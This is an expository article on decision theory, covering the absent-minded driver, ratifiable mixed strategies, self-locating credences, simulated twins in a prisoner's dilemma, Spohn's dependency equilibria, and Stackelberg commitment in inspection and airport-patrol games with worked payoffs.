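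Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that a plan is ratifiable under this rule exactly when no small shift of probability towards a pure act would raise V to first order. With two acts, this means V′ is zero if p lies between 0 and 1, not positive if p = 0, and not negative if p = 1.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a plan can meet this condition without being the best. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 4. Then V(p) = 1 − p + 4p², and the best plan is to always continue, which is worth 4. But always leaving, which is worth 1, is also ratifiable. A driver who expects to leave at every exit is sure that he is at the first, and he thinks that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get nothing. The worst plan, p = 1/8, is also ratifiable and is worth about 0.94.

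An observation by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern leads to another example. In the bar, the driver values the original trip at 4/3, but at an exit he values it at 1.6, so he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to end it there. Suppose someone offers him 1.4 at every exit. If he expects to refuse and keep using his coin, refusing looks better each time, and he averages 4/3. If he expects to accept, he is sure that he is at the first exit and can't do better than taking the 1.4. Both plans are ratifiable, but only accepting is optimal. He has to compare whole plans to discover this, as he would have done in the bar.

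The theorem also requires that the agent can randomise. If the driver can't, his best plan is always to continue, but neither continuing nor exiting is ratifiable. Aumann, Hart and Perry thought this case uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the paradox arises there in full, and that a theory of rational choice shouldn't have to assume that the agent can randomise.

The theorem assumes that the driver's decision points fall into separate groups, so that if he can't tell the second exit from the first, he can't tell the first from the second either. But a driver might recognise the first exit and be unsure at the second. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, constructs a counterexample to the theorem for problems without separate groups, and shows that an agent with more information may do worse in such problems.

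Aumann, Hart and Perry's method still finds the best plan if there is also a motel worth 1 at the first exit. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, claims that it finds no solution in this case, and objects that the method works only for particular payoffs. But with the motel, V(p) is 1 + 3p − 3p², which peaks at p = 1/2. At that p, the driver's credence in being at the first exit is 2/3, and leaving and continuing are both worth 2, so the method finds this plan.

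### A kicker who might be the keeper's copy

The theorem also applies to a predictor who runs a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues consider the possibility, which Neal also raised, that an agent in Newcomb's problem is the predictor's simulation. If the agent gives this credence 1/2, CDT recommends one-boxing, because it is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000).

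The same reasoning changes the causal answer to the penalty problem. Suppose the keeper runs a copy of the kicker and dives to whichever side the copy chooses. At p = 0.5, the real kicker raises his chance of scoring by 0.10 if he shoots left instead of right. If the copy chooses left instead of right, the keeper dives left, which lowers the real kicker's chance by 0.10. A kicker who thinks he is equally likely to be the real kicker or the copy is therefore indifferent, so 0.5 is now ratifiable. At 9/14, the old ratifiable p, the real kicker is indifferent but the copy would rather choose right. The direct effect and the reaction effect are now causal effects of two different choices, the real kicker's and the copy's, and the kicker doesn't know which one he is making.

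This works only if the copy wants the real kicker to score and neither of them can tell which one he is. It doesn't help against a keeper who forecasts p from the kicker's record without simulating him. Cooper and colleagues consider the view that an agent should identify with any accurate prediction of him, even one that isn't a simulation, because the prediction behaves exactly as he does. A causal theorist who is sure he is the real kicker will reject that view and can then keep treating the keeper's odds as fixed.

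### Halfers, thirders and a third answer

Generalised Thirding takes its name from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and make her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads. Halfers say 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way and so has learned nothing about the coin.

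A halfer driver gives each possible trip the probability he gave it in the bar, then divides that probability equally among the exits on the trip. His credence of being at the first exit is 1 − p/2, or 2/3 when p is 2/3, compared with the thirder's 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein describe both rules and say they have no firm view about which is right.

Schwarz argues that the paradox arises only for thirders. He considers a driver who follows EDT and takes his choice of p now as evidence that he chooses the same p at the other exit. If this driver has halfer credences, the value of each p at an exit is 4p − 3p², as it is in the bar, so he chooses 2/3. Schwarz counts it as an advantage that this approach also ranks every other coin. For instance, a fair coin is worth 1.25 in both places.

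With thirder credences, the evidential driver's expected payoff at an exit is

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) = 2V(p)/(1 + p).

This has a maximum of about 1.67, at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. But it is the average payoff per exit, not per trip. A trip that ends at home or at the motel counts twice, because the driver sees two exits on it, while a trip that ends in the disastrous area counts once. A driver who uses 0.53 averages only 1.275 per trip.

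The answer of 0.53 also depends on a detail that shouldn't matter. The forum post *The absent-minded variations* adds a decision point after the first exit. The driver can't tell it from the other two, and he gets 0 whatever he does there. Every trip now has two decision points, so averaging over decision points is the same as averaging over trips, and the best p is 2/3 again.

Under CDT, the halfer goes wrong. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows this for variants of Sleeping Beauty in which the total payoff is a sum of contributions from separate wakings. A thirder who follows CDT maximises the payoff expected before the experiment, but a halfer may not, because she gives too little weight to wakings that belong to a long series. A halfer driver makes a similar mistake. At q = 2/3, holding his probability of continuing at the other exit fixed, he values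 leaving at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he wants to continue. He values the two acts equally only when q is about 0.743.

| Credences | Holding the other exit fixed (CDT) | Letting both exits change together (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | p = 0.667, averaging 1.333 per trip | p = 0.528, averaging 1.275 |
| Halfer | p = 0.743, averaging 1.316 per trip | p = 0.667, averaging 1.333 |

Two of the four combinations of decision theory and credences reach the optimum. A causal driver considers one exit at a time, so he has to give a trip with two exits twice the weight. An evidential driver already takes both exits into account when he evaluates a p, so if he also doubles the weight of two-exit trips, he counts those trips twice. We therefore can't use the payoffs to tell which credences are correct unless we first settle which decision theory is correct.

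### Bets at the exits

Someone who favours 0.53 can argue that the driver learns something on the road. Suppose each trip has two equally likely times. At the first, the driver reaches the first exit. At the second, he either reaches the second exit or is already in the disastrous area. Seeing an exit rules out the disastrous area, and updating on this by Bayes' rule gives the thirder's credences. On this view, the driver is rational to plan 2/3 in the bar and to choose 0.53 on the road, because his evidence has changed.

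A second argument is that a driver without thirder credences can be exploited. Take a driver with p = 2/3, whose chance of avoiding the disastrous area is also 2/3, and suppose he keeps that credence when he sees an exit. In the bar, a bookmaker offers him a bet that wins $4 if he avoids the disastrous area and loses $8 if he doesn't. At every exit, she offers another that loses $3 if he avoids it and wins $6 if he doesn't. Each bet looks fair to him. But if he avoids the disastrous area, he reaches two exits, so he wins $4 and loses $3 twice. If he doesn't, he loses $8 and wins $6. He is $2 worse off either way. A thirder's credence at an exit is 4/5, so he refuses the second bet and avoids the sure loss. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar scheme in which a driver with halfer credences loses money on average.

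The second argument supports thirder credences only for a driver who evaluates each bet by itself. If a halfer realises that he will make the same decision at both exits, he knows that accepting would lose him $6 with probability 2/3 and win him $6 with probability 1/3. He would lose $2 on average, so he refuses. But the calculation that gives 0.53 assumes that the driver chooses the same p at both exits. If he instead evaluates p one exit at a time, as with the bets, thirder credences again give 2/3.

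*The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry, separates the question of credences from the choice of route. A passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket at each exit, which pays $100 if the car goes past both, and the car continues with probability 1/2 each time. The chance of a prize is 1/4 at the start, so a ticket bought then loses $5 on average. At the second exit the chance is 1/2, so a ticket bought there gains $20 on average. If he buys one at every exit, he makes an average of $5 per trip. He can therefore reasonably refuse a ticket at the start and accept one at an exit, even though he knew he would come to an exit. But valuing a ticket more at an exit gives him no reason to want the driver to change p.

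### What people do in the laboratory

Levati, Uhl and Zultan, in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, tested whether people change their minds as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does. Participants played a game of absentmindedness and chose strategies separately for the planning stage and the action stage. The experimenters found systematic inconsistencies between the two stages across ten sets of payoffs and four variations of the procedure. They concluded that real decisions under absentmindedness are prone to such inconsistencies when people can't commit in advance.

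The experiment suggests that Aumann, Hart and Perry's account, on which the best plan gives no reason for second thoughts, describes people's choices poorly. The account allows some deviation, because a driver who has planned the best p and holds his probability at the other exit fixed is indifferent between all values of p once he is on the road. But indifference alone would give people no reason to deviate systematically. The experiment doesn't show that the participants had a good reason to change their plans.

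## A twin whose cooperation rises with yours

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate by keeping silent or to defect by testifying. Each is better off defecting whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. If the prisoners are twins who think alike, either twin's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. The absent-minded driver could be sure that he would use the same probability at the other exit, but twins may resemble each other less closely. One twin's probability of cooperating may then rise with the other's along a curve, without always being equal to it.

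Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and can each cooperate by staying silent. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides twice, because a sleeping drug makes her forget the first occasion, and she helps Dorothea only if she stays silent both times. If she does, Dorothea gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Otherwise Dorothea gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. So if Theodora's odds of staying silent are fixed, Dorothea gains 2 by defecting. Whatever Dorothea does, she gets 3 more if Theodora stays silent both times.

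Suppose Dorothea cooperates with probability p and believes that Theodora then cooperates with probability F(p) on each occasion, by independent draws. Theodora keeps silent both times with probability F(p)², so

V(p) = 2(1−p) + 3F(p)².

### A more indecisive twin

In the first version of the story, Theodora acts much like Dorothea for middling values of p but never becomes as decided:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

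This curve rises from 1/6 at p = 0 to 5/6 at p = 1 and is steepest in the middle.

| p | Theodora cooperates on one occasion | She cooperates on both | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 2.083 |
| 0.36 | 0.364 | 0.132 | 1.677 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.750 |
| 0.88 | 0.807 | 0.651 | 2.193 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 2.083 |

Both pure acts are worth exactly 25/12. The best p is about 0.88, worth about 2.19, and the worst is about 0.36. The slope of V explains this pattern:

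V′(p) = −2 + 24p(1−p)F(p).

The direct effect of cooperating more often is always −2 per unit of probability. The reaction effect is zero at both ends, where F is flat, and large in between. If Dorothea is certain to cooperate, she can start defecting occasionally with almost no effect on how often Theodora cooperates. By lowering p to 0.88, she gains 0.24 from her own defections and loses only about 0.13 because Theodora cooperates less. Near p = 0, cooperating a little more lowers Dorothea's payoff, because it hardly changes how often Theodora cooperates.

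In the second version, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's chance of cooperating on both occasions is the same, so F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1). Squaring F removes the root, and

V(p) = 2(1 − (0.8p + 0.1)) + 3(0.8p + 0.1) = 2.1 + 0.8p.

Full cooperation is now best, with an expected payoff of 2.9, compared with 2.1 for always defecting. Each increase of 0.1 in p directly lowers Dorothea's expected payoff by 0.16 but raises it by 0.24 because Theodora cooperates more.

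### How much depends on the curve

Cooper and colleagues stipulate both curves, which represent Dorothea's beliefs about her sister. In practice she would need evidence for them, such as a record of how pairs of similar people have behaved. Knowing what Theodora does when Dorothea is certain to cooperate or certain to defect would not be enough. If F were a straight line between the same endpoints, 1/6 + (2/3)p, it would agree with the first curve at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and would never differ from it by more than about 0.064. But V would then be lowest at p = 1/2, the two pure acts would be best, and V would be only 1.94 at p = 0.88.

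If Dorothea thinks the curve and the line equally likely, her best p is about 0.96, which is worth less than 0.01 more than always cooperating. So the case for mixing depends on her knowing the shape of F quite precisely. The case for cooperating rather than defecting can depend less on F's exact shape. If Theodora matched her exactly, with F(p) = p, always cooperating would be worth 3 and always defecting would be worth 2.

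The origin of F also matters to a causal theorist, because it determines when Dorothea could have influenced Theodora. Cooper and colleagues make this point about a predictor in Newcomb's problem who relies on the agent's genes. A commitment to one-boxing made at any time after birth comes too late to affect that prediction, so a causal theorist would recommend two-boxing even to someone committing in advance. If Dorothea and Theodora think alike because they have the same genes, any resolution Dorothea makes as an adult also comes too late to influence Theodora. The function V would be unchanged, but Dorothea could never have brought about the dependence it describes.

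### One vote among three

In the first version, ordinary CDT recommends defecting, since that gains 2 whatever Theodora does. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal reasoner could still reach the best p by thinking that she herself might be a simulation inside the other party's head.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, credence one half in being the simulation was enough to make a causal reasoner one-box. The same reasoning works for a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Suppose she tosses a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. A thirder gives credence 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives 1/4. The expected payoff of one-boxing is then higher than that of two-boxing by about $333,000 for the thirder and $249,000 for the halfer.

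A single simulation would produce a straight-line response, so Theodora's curve requires more than one. In the model, Theodora simulates Dorothea's choice three times on each occasion, with a fresh random draw each time. She then makes the majority choice with probability 5/6 and the opposite choice with probability 1/6. The probability that at least two of the three simulated choices are cooperative is 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p).

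Dorothea might now be herself or any of six copies, three for each occasion. Under Generalised Thirding, she gives credence 6/7 to being a copy. A copy's vote matters only if the other two copies on that occasion disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1−p). Her vote then changes Theodora's probability of cooperating by 2/3. This helps the real Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. A copy therefore expects to gain 4p(1−p)F(p) by cooperating, while the real Dorothea would lose 2. Weighting these by her credences gives

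(6/7)·4p(1−p)F(p) − (1/7)·2 = V′(p)/7.

Cooperating and defecting thus look equally good wherever V is flat. Both the best p and the worst p are ratifiable, because V is flat at the top of a peak and at the bottom of a trough. Dorothea compares the two choices while taking her p everywhere else as given, so her comparison measures only the slope of V. Her indifference at 0.36 is fragile, because cooperating looks better if p is slightly higher and defecting looks better if it is slightly lower.

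Always defecting is also ratifiable. If Dorothea expects every copy to defect, no single vote can change the majority, so the only effect of cooperating would be to lower her payoff by 2 if she is real. For the same reason, always cooperating is not ratifiable. Her three ratifiable choices are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, and her beliefs about where she is don't favour the last one. She has to compare their values of V, as the driver had to compare whole plans.

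The figure of 6/7 has no special significance. If Theodora ran a fourth copy on each occasion and ignored it, Dorothea's credence in being a copy would rise to 8/9, but the same values of p would be ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues say that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, so a critic may object that they have worked backwards from the answer. The model does show that the answer is compatible with causal reasoning, but it gives Dorothea no independent reason to believe that her sister is running copies of her.

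### Responses that simulations can reproduce

With a fixed number of simulations, F must be a polynomial. For two acts, Cooper and colleagues prove that a polynomial qualifies only if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does, or is the constant 0 or 1, and that every such polynomial qualifies. The polynomial 4p(1−p) fails this test because it equals 1 at p = 1/2. It also equals 0 at p = 0, so Theodora would have to defect whenever all the copies defect. At p = 1/2 they sometimes all do, however many she runs, so she couldn't be certain to cooperate there, as F(1/2) = 1 requires.

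Simulations can approximate any continuous F, including the square root in the second version, which isn't a polynomial. Theodora samples N choices, finds the fraction that are cooperative, and cooperates with the probability F assigns to that fraction. As N grows, her behaviour approaches F(p) for every p. Each copy has less influence, but there are proportionally more copies. In the second version, cooperating has an expected advantage of roughly 0.8/(2N + 1), so for large N full cooperation is the only ratifiable choice.

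In general, some sequence of ratifiable choices approaches the set of best choices as the approximation improves, but other sequences may approach other choices. An approximation can stay close to F and still have many tiny waves, which create extra points where V is flat. Cooper and colleagues give a simple problem in which, with suitable waves, any p is the limit of ratifiable choices.

If F is differentiable, Dorothea can avoid these approximations by using a model that is accurate only near the p she expects to use. Suppose that in the second version she expects to cooperate for certain. She can then model Theodora as running one copy on each occasion, and cooperating with probability 0.95 if the copy cooperates and 0.53 if it defects. These numbers give the right value and slope of F at p = 1. Dorothea's credence is 2/3 that she is one of Theodora's copies, in which case cooperating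 gains 1.2, and 1/3 that she is the copy that guides her own choice, in which case cooperating loses 1.6. In expectation, cooperating is worth about 0.27 more than defecting, so her plan is ratifiable.

If Dorothea expected to use a different p, she would need a different model, even though her choice doesn't cause Theodora to run her simulations differently. Cooper and colleagues also describe a method that uses no simulations and weights each credence by how strongly the other party responds. In the same example, this method can give Dorothea a credence of 5/6 that she is Theodora. Both methods extend the theorem for exact copies, so every best p is ratifiable.

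### Jumps and shared coins

The approach can fail if the response jumps. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who poisons a bottle of wine if she foresees any chance, however small, that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. If the agent drinks with probability p, V(p) is −100p, so the best choice is never to drink.

But an agent who expects never to drink knows that the wine is good. If she is the real agent, drinking it would gain her 1. If she is in the predictor's head, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. She would rather drink, so p = 0 isn't ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that the same result follows from any theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two conditions. For each exact copy of an agent that has a chance of existing, the theory must give her some credence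 that she is that copy and controls what it does. It must also give no credence to situations that can't arise. V itself has no jump in this example, so a jump in the predictor's response is enough to cause the failure.

The random draws must also be independent. In another version of the Adversarial Offer, the seller simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if it buys neither. With independent draws, an even mixture is again both best and ratifiable. But if the buyer and the simulation always get the same draw, any box he buys is empty, so he should buy nothing. Yet as in the original offer, at least one box always seems to him worth its price. If he is the simulation and expects the real buyer to buy nothing, he is indifferent. Any credence that he is the real buyer therefore makes him prefer to buy a box, so the best plan, buying nothing,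 isn't ratifiable.

### When each player depends on the other

So far Dorothea has had a response function for Theodora, and Theodora's own reasons for choosing have not mattered. If both are deciding, each player's probabilities may depend on the other's. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced an equilibrium concept for such cases in 2003. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn wants to show that cooperation can be rational even in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once.

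A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over both players' acts in which every act a player performs with positive probability has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. In one family of equilibria, each player cooperates with probability x. If one cooperates, the other does so with probability (1+x)/2, and if one defects, the other cooperates with probability x/2. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 2(1+x)/2, and defecting has 3x/2 + (1 − x/2). Both equal 1 + x, so any x from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. Joint cooperation, with x = 1, gives each player 2, and no other dependency equilibrium gives either player more.

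Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, an older concept, also allows the players' acts to depend on each other. It permits only defection here because, in Aumann's definition, a player considers departing from the plan while the other's odds stay the same.

Spohn regards the probabilities in a dependency equilibrium, such as x, as beliefs about what the players will do. A player doesn't set x by choosing a coin. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that if the players' acts are independent, a dependency equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium, in a form that allows for incomplete information. Once Dorothea knows that her p is 0.88, her act gives her no further evidence about Theodora, and defecting is worth 2 more than cooperating. Her choice of p therefore doesn't lead to a dependency equilibrium.

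The twins' acts can be correlated if neither twin knows her p. Suppose that in half of all pairs each twin cooperates with probability 0.85, and in the other half each cooperates with probability 0.15, with independent draws within every pair. If a twin doesn't know which kind of pair she is in, her own cooperation is evidence that she is in the first kind. The resulting distribution is almost exactly Spohn's equilibrium with x = 1/2.

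### Too many equilibria

If both players are certain to cooperate, the expected utility conditional on defecting is undefined. Spohn therefore considers a series of distributions that approach joint cooperation while giving every combination of acts some probability. For example, joint defection might have a small probability and one-sided defection a much smaller one. A player who defects then expects the other to defect too, and so expects about 1 instead of the 2 from cooperating. If the players' defections were independent, a defector would expect nearly 3. Joint cooperation still qualifies as a dependency equilibrium, because the definition requires only that some suitable series exists. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter definition for such cases, under which some Nash equilibria no longer count as dependency equilibria.

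Spohn's definition allows many outcomes besides cooperation. He proves that any combination of pure acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends this to games with incomplete information. In one dependency equilibrium of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each play heads half the time and their coins always match. Bob loses every round but has no reason to change, because he expects to lose whichever side he plays.

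Spohn said he couldn't offer a well-developed theory of dependency equilibria, since calculating them means solving polynomial equations. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) lays the foundations for one, and notes that a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria. Dependency equilibria typically form a curve even with two players and two acts each, as the family with parameter x does. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes this gap in dimension between the two kinds of equilibria, and studies an intermediate concept in which a graph specifies which players may depend on each other. Dependency equilibria show which dependences would be self-consistent, but players also need to know which one they are in. Dorothea knew this because her story specified F.

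### A decision that causes more than the act

Spohn raises a causal objection to his own proposal. Bob's choice can depend on Ann's if he sees hers first, but hers can't also depend on his without a causal loop. He dismissed dependency equilibria for this reason when he first thought of them in 1982. He later answered that a decision can have effects that don't come about through the act.

Spohn illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $1,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes three hours of sickness. A brain scanner will check whether the person has the intention. By noon the money has either arrived or not, so there seems to be no reason to drink, and anyone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention. Spohn treats the decision as an event before the scan that causes both the scan's result and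 the later drinking. Deciding to drink is then better than deciding not to, provided that the person doesn't expect to reopen the question. Spohn, who was a two-boxer for more than 20 years, defends one-boxing in the same way and extends the argument to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

With the scanner, the decision causally affects the money. Prisoners in separate cells can't affect each other's decisions, so any dependence between those decisions has to come from something earlier that influenced both, such as a shared upbringing. A causal theorist can accept that the twins' decisions are correlated for this reason and still maintain that Dorothea's decision has no effect on Theodora's, just as choosing an academic career has no effect on who one's father is.

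## An inspector who announces how often she inspects

When an inspector publishes the rate at which she inspects, firms read the figure and act on it. Unlike Dorothea's choice, which is only evidence of what her twin will do, the inspector's mixing probability causes the firms' response, so causal and evidential decision theorists agree that the inspector should maximise V.

Game theorists call the inspector the leader, because she fixes her strategy first. The firm is the follower, because it observes her strategy and then does what is best for itself. This is Stackelberg play, and its standard example is a company that sets its output before a rival does. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, says it requires that the leader can't go back on her commitment and that the follower sees it before moving. If neither player can observe the other's strategy, they are in a simultaneous-move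 game, and the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium.

### One inspection rate with two values

Suppose an inspector decides each day whether to visit a firm, and the firm decides whether to break a rule. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the inspector's payoff, then the firm's.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −6, −3 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

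Let p be the probability that she visits and q the probability that the firm violates. A violation is worth (1−p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, to the firm. The firm therefore violates if p is below 1/4 and complies if p is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4 it is indifferent, and we assume for now that it complies.

The inspector's expected payoff is

U(p, q) = −p − 10q + 5pq.

When p is below 1/4, the firm always violates, and V(p) = −10 + 4p rises from −10 to almost −9. When p is 1/4 or higher, the firm always complies, and V(p) = −p. The best commitment is therefore p = 1/4, where V(p) = −0.25.

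In the simultaneous-move game, the inspector takes q as given. Her payoff changes by 5q − 1 per unit of p, so she wants to visit every day if q is above 1/5 and never if it is below. No pair of pure acts is an equilibrium. If she always visits, the firm complies, and if the firm always complies, she has no reason to visit. If she never visits, the firm violates, and she then wants to visit. The only equilibrium is p = 1/4 and q = 1/5, where her payoff is −2.

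She inspects equally often in both games, but the firm behaves differently. At p = 1/4 every q is a best reply for the firm, and her payoff is −0.25 − 8.75q. In the simultaneous game, the firm has to violate a fifth of the time to keep her willing to inspect, so p = 1/4 is ratifiable only if the firm violates that often. A committed inspector inspects at that rate whatever the firm does, so the firm can comply every day.

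von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same pattern when an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods. An inspector who can commit uses the same randomised schedule as one who can't, but the other side then acts legally for as long as inspections remain, where it would otherwise have mixed.

### Why an announcement is not enough

Once the inspector expects the firm to comply, a visit only lowers her payoff by 1. If she has announced p = 1/4, she would gain an average of 0.25 a day by never inspecting. The firm can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the announcement unless something stops her from skipping inspections.

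The kicker faced the same temptation after settling on an even mixture. The inspector does better if she can bind herself, for example by having an outside body make the draw and check that she acts on it. A causal decision theorist would pay up to 1.75 a day for this arrangement, which is the difference between −2 and −0.25.

The firm's behaviour at exactly 1/4 also matters. If it violates when indifferent, V is −9 at 1/4 and −p just above it, so there is no best p, as with the predictor who fills the box only if one-boxing is more likely than not. The inspector loses little, however, because she can announce 0.26 and get −0.26.

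Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. One justification is that she can make the reply she wants strictly better for him while giving up almost none of her own payoff. Another is that, in this example, any other way of breaking the tie leaves her without a best choice, so no equilibrium of the game with commitment could include it.

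### A firm that makes mistakes

The value of −0.25 depends on a firm that notices arbitrarily small differences. Suppose instead that its probability of violating follows a logit response,

f(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(1−4p))),

where 1 − 4p is what a violation is worth to it and λ measures how sensitive it is to that amount. At λ = 0 the firm tosses a fair coin, and as λ grows it approaches the perfect reasoner. The table uses λ = 10.

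| p | Probability of a violation | V against the erring firm | V against the perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.881 | −8.13 | −9.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | −4.63 | −0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.119 | −1.31 | −0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.018 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| 0.395 | 0.003 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.00005 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

At p = 1/4 the firm gets the same payoff from either act, so it violates half the time and the inspector's average payoff is about −4.6. Her best p is now about 0.395, which gives her about −0.42. She inspects more often than a perfect reasoner would require, but the extra visits lower her payoff much less than the violations they prevent would.

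Inspecting too little is much worse than inspecting too much. She loses about 0.08 if p is 0.1 above its best value and about 1.1 if it is 0.1 below. An inspector who is unsure of the firm's payoffs or of λ should therefore lean towards a higher rate.

How far above the threshold the inspector should set p depends on how erratic the firm is. With λ = 100, the best p is about 0.27, close to the threshold. With λ = 2, the firm barely responds to small differences in payoff, so the best p is much higher, about 0.75, and gives the inspector about −0.86.

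An inspector who treats the firm's behaviour as fixed also does badly here. She is indifferent only if the firm violates a fifth of the time, which happens at p = 0.285 when λ is 10. At that violation rate, every p is worth −2, so she gains nothing from the firm's sensitivity to her choice.

### When commitment helps

An optimal commitment to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in her favor. To show this, Conitzer supposes that she commits to her equilibrium strategy. Every act the follower performed in that equilibrium is still a best reply, and he now chooses the best reply she likes most.

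In the inspection game, the inspector's equilibrium payoff of −2 is an average of −0.25 (weight 4/5) and −9 (weight 1/5). If she commits to an inspection probability, she gets −0.25.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a version that doesn't depend on how ties are broken. Depending on the follower's choices at ties, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs may form an interval. As a set, they are at least as good for her as her payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. Their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), adds that the interval shrinks to a single number in generic games, meaning roughly all games except those with special coincidences among the payoffs. Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players.

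The guarantee doesn't cover pure acts. For example, committing to rock in rock, paper, scissors is a mistake, because the opponent will play paper. Committing to always visit gives the inspector −1, which is better than the −2 she gets without commitment but worse than the −0.25 she gets from committing to a mixture.

She also loses the benefit of mixing if the firm can see her draw. Suppose the firm checks its car park each morning and violates whenever her car is missing. It is then effectively a draw predictor, and her payoff is −10 + 9p, which is highest at p = 1. In Conitzer's terms, she is randomising over which pure act to commit to rather than committing to a mixed strategy.

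Commitment makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the most a player can guarantee herself when her opponent knows her mixture is what she would get if both played optimally without observing each other. The kicker who gets 0.661 at p = 5/14 against a perfectly informed keeper would therefore get the same if both chose at once.

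In other games, commitment can make it worth choosing an action that is always worse. Conitzer gives this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from Up than from Down, whatever the follower does. Without commitment she plays Up, he replies with Left, and she gets 1. If she commits to Down, he plays Right and she gets 2. If she commits to playing each with equal probability, he is indifferent between Left and Right, and she gets 2.5 if he chooses Right.

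Two-boxing has the same kind of advantage over one-boxing, but a two-boxer can still accept the 50-50 mixture here, because she commits to it before the follower moves.

### One linear program for each reply

With two acts on each side, the leader can find the best commitment by checking where the follower's reply changes. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method in 2006 that handles any number of acts. For each of the follower's acts, the leader finds the mixture that is best for her among those that make that act a best reply. She then uses whichever of these mixtures gives her the highest payoff.

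Each of these questions is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the leader's probabilities. If the follower replies with j, the leader's expected payoff is the sum of her payoffs against j, each weighted by the probability of the act that yields it. The constraints are that the probabilities are not negative and add up to 1, and that j gives the follower at least as much as each of his other acts.

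Suppose an airport has one dog team and two terminals, A and B. An attacker can attack either terminal or stay away. The defender's payoff comes first.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog team in A | 0, −3 | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Dog team in B | −10, 5 | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the probability that the team is in A. The attacker expects 5 − 8p from attacking A, 5p − 3 from attacking B, and 0 from staying away. The three programs have these results.

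| Reply | Values of p that make it best | Defender's payoff | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | up to 8/13 | −10(1−p) | 8/13, worth −3.85 |
| Attack B | from 8/13 | −4p | 8/13, worth −2.46 |
| Stay away | none | | |

The program for staying away has no solution because it requires p to be at least 5/8 and at most 3/5. The best commitment is therefore p = 8/13, about 0.615, with the attacker choosing B. If the defender split the team's time evenly, she would average −5 because the attacker would choose A. Putting more weight on the more valuable terminal halves her loss but can't prevent an attack.

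The method is fast enough for large games. Trying mixtures one by one would be impractical, since a leader with ten acts has about four trillion mixtures even if she considers only whole percentages. Conitzer points out that linear programs can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Nobody knows an equally fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games.

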